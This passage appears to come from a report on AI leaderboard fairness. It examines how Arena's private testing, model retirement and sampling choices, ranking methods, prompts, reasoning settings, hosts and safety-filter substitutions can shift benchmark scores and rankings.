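The recommendations Arena hasn't adopted include the two that would most directly prevent developers from publishing only their best score. Developers can't withdraw a model that is already public once Arena starts testing it, and Arena publishes the score when testing ends. A university group that releases its model before testing therefore has to accept whatever score it gets, while a company that tests before release can keep a bad score private.

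Arena also partly addressed the problem in May 2025, when it began to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once (LMArena, 2025). The label stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested exactly ten variants avoided the label, although testing ten identical models with 3,000 votes each would already inflate the best score by almost 10 points. The label could also come off while the score was still inflated. If Arena kept the old votes, a score that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points too high after 2,000 more.

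On 18 September 2025 Arena replaced this rule with a broader one. It now marks the score of any model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. A developer can no longer avoid the label by testing fewer variants. But the current policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether Arena discards the earlier votes when it removes the label.

Arena has also written rules that Maverick's entry would have broken. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly promise to release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

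Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Its current policy omits the 20% limit on votes that appeared in the May 2025 version. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least a fifth of comparisons must be between public models only, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80%.

Willison asked for a footnote beside each top score giving the number of variants the developer had tested and their scores. Developers might object to publishing the scores, because these could reveal something about models they have chosen not to sell, but the number of variants would reveal much less. With that number and the number of votes each variant received, readers could estimate how many points of a launch-day score might be due to luck.

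## Which models are listed, shown and removed

Private testing lets a developer choose which of its own models the public sees. The leaderboard's operator makes similar choices about every developer's models when it decides whether to admit a model, how often to show it to voters, when to retire it and whether to include it in a headline chart. A model that isn't admitted has no public score. If a model rarely appears, its score is imprecise and its developer collects less data. Retiring a model freezes its record and can shift the scores of the models that remain. Leaving a model out of a headline chart doesn't change its score, but many readers look only at that chart.

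### Getting on the list

Arena lists only models that the public can use. Under its October 2026 policy, Arena accepts a model if anyone can download its weights, if it has a public API with transparent prices, or if it runs in a public service such as ChatGPT. The developer must keep the model available for at least 30 days, or Arena takes it off the leaderboard. This policy is slightly stricter than Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* from April that year, which required only that a model be available to the public. The October policy requires availability to "the global public", so a proprietary model sold in a single country would no longer qualify.

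Epoch AI's main aim is to track the best performance available, so it tests the main companies' leading releases first. It is also interested in open-weight and non-US models because it wants to study how performance varies with a model's openness, country of origin and the amount of computing used to train it. In its own tests, it reports only models that it can run itself, which excludes those their developers kept for internal use, such as Google's early PaLM and Gopher.

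Neither approach guarantees a small developer a place. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* described decisions to add models as "rather ad-hoc" and based on the community's perceived interest. This rule fails the name-swap test, because people take more interest in a new model from OpenAI than in an equally good one from a company they haven't heard of. Epoch AI's order of priority has a similar effect, though readers can at least see which models will probably come later.

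Models are often missing from a leaderboard for innocent reasons. One is a shortage of votes. *Chatbot Arena* reports that users cast only 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024. Each vote involves two models, so collecting 1,000 votes for each of 243 models at that rate would have taken two to four months. Some benchmarks cost too much to run on every model, and some models have no API. A developer may also withdraw or replace a model. On 24 June 2026, for example, Arena replaced a preview version of Qwen3.7 Plus with the finished version on its leaderboard for models that interpret images.

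A site can also remove a model from one section and keep it in another. Arena warns users that it may remove models from the modes in which they choose a model by name, to keep the platform running reliably. Those models may still appear in anonymous voting.

### How often voters see a model

Arena's founders proposed a sampling rule that ignored who made a model. It favoured whichever pair of models would gain the most precision from one more vote. For a pair with n votes,

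chance of being shown ∝ s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where s measures how much the votes for that pair vary. If two pairs vary equally, the rule shows a pair with 100 votes about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000.

Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using this rule in early 2025. They measured each model's sampling rate, the share of a day's comparisons that included it, and recorded for each developer the highest rate any of its models reached.

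| Developer | Highest daily sampling rate, January to March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka, a small startup | 3.3% |

By the study's count, about 38 public models were still in regular use that spring. If all of them had appeared equally often, each would have been in roughly 5% of comparisons.

These peaks overstate the usual differences. A developer with many models or a recent launch is more likely to have a high peak. The daily figures are also noisy. If the study's 5,864 comparisons were spread evenly over three months, each day had about 65, and a model with a true rate of 20% would often have recorded anything from 10% to 30%. Picking the highest day therefore favors lucky results, much as picking the best private score does. But luck could hardly raise a rate from 5% to 34% on a day with 65 comparisons.

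Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise and, like private testing, gives its developer more prompts, but it doesn't in itself raise the score.

LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. That is a reasonable aim for a free site that depends on people coming back, but it is harder to reconcile with the December 2024 policy, which, according to Singh and colleagues, had committed Arena to a consistent sampling rate across models. Arena was more open in its April 2026 policy, which described sampling as "typically uniform" but allowed increases for "new and/or leading public models". The October version keeps "typically uniform" but no longer mentions new or leading models, referring only generally to adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. Readers therefore know less about how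 Arena samples models, though its practice may not have changed.

### Counting the removals

Singh and colleagues also used the leaderboard's published history to find models that Arena had stopped showing. They called a removal silent if Arena had cut a model's sampling rate almost to zero without notifying anyone. By late April 2025 they had counted 205 silent removals among 243 public models, while Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. (The two groups must overlap, because together they add up to 252.)

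Arena removed open models more often than proprietary ones. It had stopped showing 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary models. A proprietary model was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to remain in use.

The study also reports that 64% of the silently removed models were open-weight or open-source, which makes the imbalance sound larger than it was. Applying the three removal rates to the number of models of each type gives about 205 removals, of which about 109, or roughly 53%, were open. The 64% may describe a narrower group, such as removed models that were missing from Arena's list. Just over half of all the models were open, so if Arena had removed every type at the same rate, about 105 of the 205 would have been open. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

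The comparison doesn't account for a model's age or quality either. Proprietary models tended to have higher Arena scores, so retiring low-scoring models of every type would also have removed more open ones. The audit is therefore only modest evidence of bias against open models.

The silent removals that Singh and colleagues found are much better evidence of poor disclosure. In its reply, LMArena disputed several of the study's figures but not the number of removals, and it promised to mark retired models clearly. It has recorded retirements in a public list since 15 June 2025. Singh and colleagues repeated the finding when they presented the study at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

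Arena's rules for retiring models are still loose. In early 2025, it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if the developer had two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three other companies offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough, and that prices vary between hosts. The October 2026 policy gives examples of reasons to retire a model: it is no longer public, a newer version exists, or several companies offer cheaper and better ones. Arena can retire a model for other reasons too.

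Singh and colleagues propose retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models within each category (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) once their scores have settled. This would stop one category from being removed faster than another. It could also mean keeping a weak open model while retiring a stronger proprietary one, and the weak model would use votes that might have gone to comparisons between more evenly matched models.

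Outsiders can now check some of these decisions, because Arena publishes its full leaderboard history. They could count the retired models that met one of the stated conditions, then look for models that met the same condition but stayed. If most of those models belonged to Arena's customers, that would be suspicious. Design Arena's *Changelog* also records additions and removals, so a similar check may be possible there.

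### How a removal can change other scores

After retiring a model, Arena still uses old votes between that model and current ones, because these votes contain information about the current models. The old votes can mislead if voters' questions have changed since.

Singh and colleagues simulated how removing a model affects a leaderboard's ranking when the mix of tasks changes. They used four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of contests on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 contests came mostly from the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When they kept D throughout, the Bradley-Terry ranking reflected both tasks. When they removed D halfway, the ranking placed A and D too low and B and C too high.

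For example, if the two tasks were equally common, B would beat D 55% of the time, a lead of 35 points. If D retired after facing B only on the first task, B's recorded win rate against D would stay at 90%, a lead of 382 points. Because the method fits all the results together, this one can also change the ratings of A and C.

The questions on Arena change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from contests it had inserted into ordinary chats, where questions tended to be longer and harder and to involve more coding and instruction-following. A model retired before these changes could not benefit from them. The simulation shows that such changes can reorder a leaderboard, but its win rates were invented, so it can't show how much the changes have affected Arena.

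In December 2023, Arena's operators noticed that a retired version of GPT-4 scored 1,201, while its replacement scored 1,152. In their *Chatbot Arena* update, they wondered whether users had changed, or whether the old version had an unfair advantage because it had never faced newer models. They put it back into use and collected 1,000 new votes. It still did well, so the old score seems to have been sound. This check is possible only while someone still hosts the retired model.

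Removing models could also split the network of comparisons. Suppose A has played only B, and C has played only D. The votes may put A 100 points above B and C 100 points above D, but adding 500 points to both C and D would fit the votes equally well. More votes within each pair would not settle whether A or C is better. Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with too few links between them, and the ranking method put four of them in the wrong order.

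They didn't show that Arena's network had actually split, and a complete split is unlikely as long as each new model is compared with some established ones. A long chain of comparisons is a more realistic problem. If ten generations of models separate an old model from a new one, and each link has an independent standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 13 points.

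In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) measured how much a ranking can depend on one model. From a set of about 57,000 Arena votes on 64 models, they deleted the model with the greatest influence on the ranking and all its votes, which made up 6.2% of the data. Another 28 models changed rank, by up to ten places, and there were five changes to the top ten.

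This result is close to a worst case. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and its votes, whereas Arena keeps a retired model's old votes. The dataset was also small, with about 1,800 votes per model, compared with about 43,000 on the main leaderboard in November 2026. Many of the models that moved were probably almost tied. On another dataset, MT-Bench, deleting the most influential model removed 30.3% of the comparisons but changed no other model's rank.

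### What reweighting can fix

Arena's main technical defence is that it reweights votes. According to its policy, this keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". The method gives each vote a weight of

1 / (probability of showing that pair)

If Arena shows one pair of models in 1,000 contests and another in 100, each vote on the second pair counts ten times as much, so the two pairs have equal influence overall. Arena introduced an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025. It acknowledged that reweighting widens the confidence intervals, because a few votes can carry a lot of weight.

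Reweighting the votes is a good answer to the complaint that popular models appear more often, but it doesn't work for pairs that Arena can never show. The founders' derivation requires every pair to have some chance of appearing. A model retired in 2024 has no chance of being paired with one released in 2026, so there are no votes to reweight and the formula would divide by zero.

If every model had a single fixed strength, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the network stayed connected, the missing pairs wouldn't bias the scores, but neither would uneven sampling, even without reweighting. Reweighting helps when the assumption is only roughly true, which is also when missing pairs can bias the scores. Arena's claim is therefore too strong, although the remaining error may well be small.

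Arena could measure that error by recalculating the scores from recent votes between current models. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month. Outsiders could do the recalculation for all current models if they had all the votes. LMArena promised in 2025 to publish every vote used for the public leaderboard, but the October 2026 policy mentions releasing only "a fraction of the data".

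### How a third model can reverse two others

Adding or removing a model can reverse the order of two others even when every score is correct and the tasks stay the same. Suppose an operator ranks three models on five tasks, giving 2 points for first place on a task, 1 for second and 0 for last.

| | Order of the models | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
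| Two tasks | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B leads A by 7 points to 6. If the operator removes C, A leads B by three tasks to two. C was never close to winning, but its inclusion gave B an extra point on every task and A an extra point on only three.

The same thing can happen on a voting site. If voters compared each pair equally often and preferred the models in these proportions, the Bradley-Terry method would rank B above A with C included and A above B without C.

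This ranking lacks a property that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) explains that, for benchmarks, this property means the order of two models should depend only on how each test compares those two. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can always satisfy both this condition and a few other reasonable ones. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applied voting rules to AI benchmarks, warns that submitting a new system can change the relative order of existing ones.

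Letting C affect whether A or B ranks first has some justification. C's results show that B never came last, whereas A did so twice, so a buyer who wants a reliable all-rounder might prefer B. But it gives the operator another way to choose the winner, by keeping or removing C. If B's developer also made C, that developer would take first place because the operator kept its outdated model on the list.

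A plain average of test scores avoids the problem, because A's average doesn't depend on whether C is present. But a developer can still raise its model's average by training it on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats models as candidates in an election and tasks as voters, so training on a task's test data is like bribing a voter. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many tasks a developer would have to corrupt to put its model first, assuming that the model would then get a perfect score on those tasks and its scores on the others wouldn't change.

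They compared four scoring rules on two sets of results: 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Each percentage below is the share of tasks that the median model's developer would need to corrupt.

| Scoring rule | What it compares | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Can a third model reverse two others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average score across tasks | 28% | 54% | No |
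| Median score | Middle score across tasks | 40% | 50% | No |
| Pairwise majority | Which of two models does better on more tasks | 51% | 50% | No |
| Mean win rate | Average share of models that a model equals or beats | 78% | 92% | Yes |

Mean win rate, which works much like the points in the example, was the hardest to rig in both sets. It is also the only one of the four in which a third model can reverse the order of two others. Adopting it protects an operator better from cheating developers but makes readers more dependent on the operator's choice of models. HELM, a set of evaluations from Stanford, originally used mean win rate. According to Gordienko and colleagues, a new version switched to mean scores in 2025, partly because win rates depended on which models were compared.

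Pairwise majority seems like a good compromise, although it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There was no such cycle at the top of either set of results.

The medians also describe typical models, most of which are far from first place. Strong models need fewer corrupted tasks to reach it, and the advantage of mean win rate is less clear for them. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could have reached first place with five or fewer corrupted tasks under mean win rate, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.98% under the mean. Assuming perfect scores can overstate the benefit of cheating, since leaked test data may help a model only a little and can make it worse at other tasks.

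### Headline charts and missing rivals

A headline chart usually shows a handful of models out of hundreds, and which ones appear depends on what counts as one entry. On 27 July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard twice, at two levels of reasoning effort. Separate entries help buyers choose a setting, but they also take up places on the chart. If three companies each held three of the top nine places, a university group with the next-best model would be tenth by entry but fourth by developer, and a chart of the top five entries would leave it out.

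Developers can also choose which leaderboard to advertise. In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking for expert questions and eight more for occupations such as law and medicine. If ten equally good models competed on nine leaderboards with independent results, each model would have a 61% chance of leading at least one. The real chance is lower because Arena's leaderboards share many votes, but a first place is still weaker evidence of a model's quality when its developer had several chances to win one.

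Developers have the most freedom in their own launch charts, where they choose both the tests and the rival models. If a model ranks fourth out of seven, a chart comparing it only with the three models below it would show it in first place, even with every number correct. No study appears to have counted how often developers leave out their strongest rivals.

A rival model may be missing from a comparison for reasons other than selective inclusion. It may have come out only a few days earlier, or it may have been too expensive to test on that benchmark. An omission is more suspicious when the rival was already public and had a published score on the same test. The best evidence would be a series of launches in which a developer included a rival while the rival was behind and dropped it once the rival moved ahead.

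## Prompts, settings and the version of the model tested

A leaderboard operator also has to decide how to run the models it ranks. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to settings but couldn't say which ones, because organisations that publish results often leave out the prompt and the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers).

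Gaps that large seem to be unusual. Epoch AI later compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for one leading model from each of eight developers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and six of these were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If neither side tended to get higher scores, the developers would have the higher score in at least six of the seven cases about 6% of the time. Developers may therefore tend to report slightly higher scores, but the comparison is too imprecise to show whether they do.

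### Prompts and answer formats

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. These included the plain prompt used by Stanford's HELM, one that told the model to reason step by step, and two from software that used practice questions to search for good instructions and worked examples. Switching from the HELM prompt to each model's best prompt raised scores by about 6 points on average and changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks.

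| Benchmark | Models | HELM prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0% / 81.1% | 84.2% / 90.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1% / 76.3% | 78.4% / 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% / 21.0% | 34.7% / 35.3% |
| GPQA | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.6% / 57.0% | 68.4% / 64.1% |

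The ranking reverses in the first three pairs. The GSM8K result is the most convincing, because GPT-4o's final lead of 6.5 points is well outside the margin of error. The new leads in the other two are small enough to be due to chance. Picking the best of five prompts by their test scores also inflates the result, by up to about 1.5 points on a test of 1,000 questions.

Most of the improvement came from asking models to reason step by step, which helped some models much more than others. The small open-weight model Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points from its best prompts, while OpenAI's o3 Mini, which already reasons before answering, gained only 2.3.

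Newer reasoning models may be less sensitive to wording. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with several prompts and temperatures, and the model's GPQA Diamond scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test is short enough that chance could explain that spread. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), changing the randomness settings of four recent models moved their scores on two benchmarks by at most 1.6 points.

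Once a model has replied, a program has to find the answer in the reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same replies by the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 GSM8K problems under three rules for finding the answer. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%. Looking for a number after a particular marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

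A format rule can push a score below the level of random guessing, as Epoch AI's did for Yi-34B-Chat. Another model, open-mistral-7b, scored 13% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing should yield 25%. If its readable answers were at least as good as guesses, at least 48% of its answers must have been unreadable. That is useful to a buyer whose software needs a fixed format. For an operator that wants to test only reasoning, one of Artificial Analysis' founders suggested in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), using a language model to extract the answer, however the tested model had written it.

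### The number of attempts

Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 shows how much the method of answering can matter. Google advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 had answered from a prompt containing five worked examples, while Gemini's score came from a method that sampled 32 chains of thought, or written lines of reasoning that each end in an answer. Google acknowledged in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

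Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives enough figures to compare the two models under four methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | About 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought, with Google's confidence rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Google's team devised the confidence rule. If enough of the 32 chains agreed, the model gave their most common answer; otherwise, it gave the single answer it would have chosen without written reasoning. The team used practice questions to set the required level of agreement separately for each model.

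Gemini led only under this last method, by 2.7 points rather than the advertised 3.6. The claim that Gemini had beaten human experts, who scored 89.8% on the benchmark, also depended on the rule. But Google applied the rule to both models and published the less flattering results too, so a careful reader of the report could see how much the method mattered. In the Latent Space interview, Artificial Analysis' founders mentioned this launch when explaining why they run tests themselves instead of copying developers' results.

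Extra attempts help even more when only one has to succeed. A model that solves a task 40% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. Artificial Analysis avoids this on several tests by counting the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. It repeats Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and CritPt five times, which makes the scores more precise without giving the models extra chances.

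### Reasoning effort and token limits

Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning they do. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings. On the version of the index used on 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 58 at the lowest setting and 66 at the highest. The highest setting used 11 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) as the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 at its maximum effort, so Claude Fable 5.1 would have ranked above or below it depending on the setting.

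The effect can be much larger on one hard test. According to the developer's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising that model's effort increased its score on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, from 25.3% to 65.6%. But more effort doesn't always help. In *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests whether models can find security flaws, GLM-5.1 passed 25.0%, 28.3% and 38.3% of trials at low, medium and high effort with feedback, and 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3% without it. The drop from low to medium effort without feedback is two trials out of 60, so it may be luck.

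An operator can't always test every model at the same effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 offers only "high" and "max", so an operator can't test it at "medium". Two models may also do different amounts of reasoning at settings with the same name. Sometimes another setting changes along with effort. In the forecasting benchmark *OracleProto* (2026), GPT-5.4 ran at a temperature of 0.7 by default but 1.0 at high effort, so a comparison of the two couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

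A limit on output tokens can stop a model before it reaches its answer. When Verma allowed Qwen3-8B 256 tokens per GSM8K problem, the model ran out on 59% of them and scored 51.6%. It scored 92.0% with 512 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024. In a separate 256-token run with thinking mode on, it spent all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. An operator that set the same 256-token limit for every model would still badly underrate those that reason before answering.

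### Software and hardware around the model

On tasks with many steps, a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Terminal-Bench results therefore list both the model and the scaffold. On one version of that test, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports small differences between three scaffolds, with DeepSeek's own doing best at maximum effort.

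The computer that runs the task can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes without clearly changing the score. Beyond that, the extra resources let the model use approaches that would otherwise have failed.

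Such limits can favour one model's approach over another's. On a statistics task in Terminal-Bench, some models first install a large set of standard software, which uses up the memory when the limit is tight. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and can continue. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the operator has documented and matched the setups. Its own models compete on these tests, but the advice applies to their leads too. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processor limits in version 4.0.

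Scores also depend on what a model can look up during a test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, reran a software benchmark called SWE-bench Multilingual with each project's history hidden and most internet access blocked, to stop models from finding existing solutions. Scores changed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.5 points for Cursor's Composer 2.5 and 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The same looser setup had therefore affected the three models unequally.

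### Identical settings or each model's best

A fair test could mean running every model with identical settings or running each with the settings that suit it best. Identical settings make it harder for an operator to give one company special help. They also stop a developer from winning merely because its engineers spent weeks adjusting the prompt.

An operator who tests every model with the same settings still has to choose those settings, and that choice could favour one company over another. In the GSM8K results of Aali and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 2.9 points with the HELM prompt. When both models received the same basic instruction through other prompting software, GPT-4o led by 7.3 points.

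Sending requests to every model in the same format can have the same effect. Epoch AI notes that most services accept a format called Chat Completions, which makes it easy to test many models with the same code. OpenAI reports scores up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified with its newer format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own format and Chat Completions. Both developers are reporting on their own products, but if the figures are right, using Chat Completions lowers MiniMax's scores far more than OpenAI's.

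Using each model's best settings avoids this problem and gives results closer to what an expert user would get. It also favours developers with the time and money to look for those settings, and it gives the operator more freedom to influence the comparison. With the prompts in the GSM8K experiment, an operator could use genuine scores to show GPT-4o ahead by 13.4 points (90.7% against 77.3%) or behind by 3.1 (81.1% against 84.2%).

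A fixed procedure for choosing settings would limit that freedom. An operator could give every model the same number of trials on practice questions, then use the best-scoring prompt on the test. Aali and colleagues did this within each of their two automated methods, and neither method used the test questions. Developers could also suggest settings, as long as the operator invited every developer to do so and adopted the settings before seeing any test results.

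Reporting both scores would show readers whether the ranking depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4o gained 9.6 points from a better prompt and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 0.2. A buyer able to adjust prompts might prefer GPT-4o, while one who planned to use the plain prompt might prefer Gemini. If one model led with both prompts, readers could be more confident in its lead.

The comparison should also include cost. Claude Fable 5.1's top score of 66 cost Artificial Analysis $3.76 per task. It scored 65 for $2.72 at the next lower effort setting, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 for $2.34. A buyer who could spend only $2.50 per task would learn little from the top score.

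### Which model is answering

A score listed under one model's name can include answers from another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5, about 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 had taken over about 8% of the tasks after safety filters flagged them. If Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 65% of those tasks, counting them all as failures would have lowered the score by about 5 points, roughly the whole lead. This estimate is rough because the tests have different weights.

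Vals AI published scores with and without counting refusals as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Counting them barely changed Claude Fable 5's overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

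Vals AI did the same for the next version in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On SRE Bench, one of the tests most affected, older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages support three different scores:

| What the score measures | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success with help from older models | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Success if any task with such help counts as a failure | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
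| Success on tasks Claude Fable 5.1 did alone | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The first score describes what a customer would get with the substitution switched on. The second describes how much Claude Fable 5.1 did without help. The third comes closest to measuring the model's ability, but it leaves out the tasks that triggered the filters, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

The difference between a model and a service also came up in June 2026, when Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, objected to a chart from Artificial Analysis, which he backs. The reply was that the chart compares services. That is reasonable, since customers buy services, but such a chart should name every model involved and apply the same rule to everyone. If a proprietary service may hand difficult or sensitive requests to a second model, a company that combines two open-weight models should be able to enter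 the pair as a service too.

Services can also change without notice. Anthropic could adjust its safety filters, for example, so a score from June might not describe the service in July. The model name in a request may not identify a fixed version either. *Hob-VL* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, used the name "deepseek-flash", which DeepSeek can point to a different model at any time. *OracleProto* combined results from 45 runs and warns that its records can't show whether a company updated a model between runs.

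### Open-weight models and their hosts

An open-weight model's score can vary with the company that hosts it, even though the downloaded parameters don't change. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score differed between them. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, and others rejected requests because they were too busy. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the right effort setting from the service that forwarded the requests, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

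Epoch AI counted these errors as failures in the experiment, although it normally fixes them before publishing a score. The results therefore overstate how much the errors would affect a careful operator's ranking. The routing company OpenRouter paid for the credits used on its platform, and Epoch AI kept control of what it published.

A model's scores can differ between hosts even when nothing obviously fails, because hosts use different software to run the models. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which one open-weight model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the prompts and hardware unchanged. Some of the variation came from default settings that an operator could correct.

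These problems affect new models most, and readers most want to see those ranked. Epoch AI found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. An operator that tests a new open-weight model through a poor host on launch day may underrate it. This risk is lower for proprietary models because their developers usually control the service that delivers them. The operator could use the open-weight model developer's own service as a reference, but might not want to send private test questions there.

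### Checking with anonymous accounts

A developer may give an operator special access to a model before its release. That model could be better than the one customers later receive, much as Meta's Arena entry differed from the Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper" policy to address this. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company opens accounts outside its own web domain, then tests intelligence and speed without the developer knowing who is running the tests. The company tells developers about the policy, and Hill-Smith said none had objected, since each wants assurance that its competitors can't manipulate the results.

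The policy is a good deterrent to large substitutions, because a developer can't know which customer is Artificial Analysis. But Artificial Analysis can only check once the public service is running. It tested both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 before release, so any correction would have come after the first headlines. Repeating the tests is also expensive. Running Humanity's Last Exam alone on Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200.

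Small differences between the private and public versions of a model would be hard to detect. Artificial Analysis aims for a 95% confidence interval of no more than one point either way on its index. If both versions had an interval that wide, their scores would need to differ by about 1.4 points to be distinguishable. A private version that was truly one point better, which can be enough to decide first place, would go undetected about seven times in ten.

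Testing through an anonymous account does not stop a developer from recognising the questions. If they came from a public benchmark, the developer could have the model reason for longer or send them to a stronger model, whoever had asked. Artificial Analysis would then get the same inflated score from its private connection and its anonymous account. There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has done this. Private questions make it harder, though a developer could still recognise them if it had kept the prompts from an earlier test. Operators could check for this by including some new questions each time and seeing whether the model does worse on them than on old ones of similar difficulty.

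## Favouring a country

A ranking has a national bias if it consistently places one country's models higher than they deserve, given what the ranking claims to measure. A gap between two countries' models doesn't by itself show bias, because one country's models may be better. The name-swap test for companies also works for countries. An operator passes if swapping the nationalities of the American and Chinese models would not have changed its choice of tasks, settings or headline.

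For an accountant choosing a model, a test of US tax law is a good guide in Ohio and a poor one in Suzhou. This becomes a problem when someone presents the test's scores as a measure of general ability.

### Language, content and judges

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's main index as a "primarily text-based, English-language evaluation suite". The company tests Chinese separately, in a Multilingual Index with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. With that many questions, a gap of less than five points between two models scoring about 85% in Chinese could easily be due to chance.

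English tests don't automatically favour American models, though. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government evaluator, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 led Kimi by 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which is in English, and by 4.5 points on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in many languages. The comparison is rough, because MMLU-Pro is the harder exam and Chinese is only one of MMMLU's languages.

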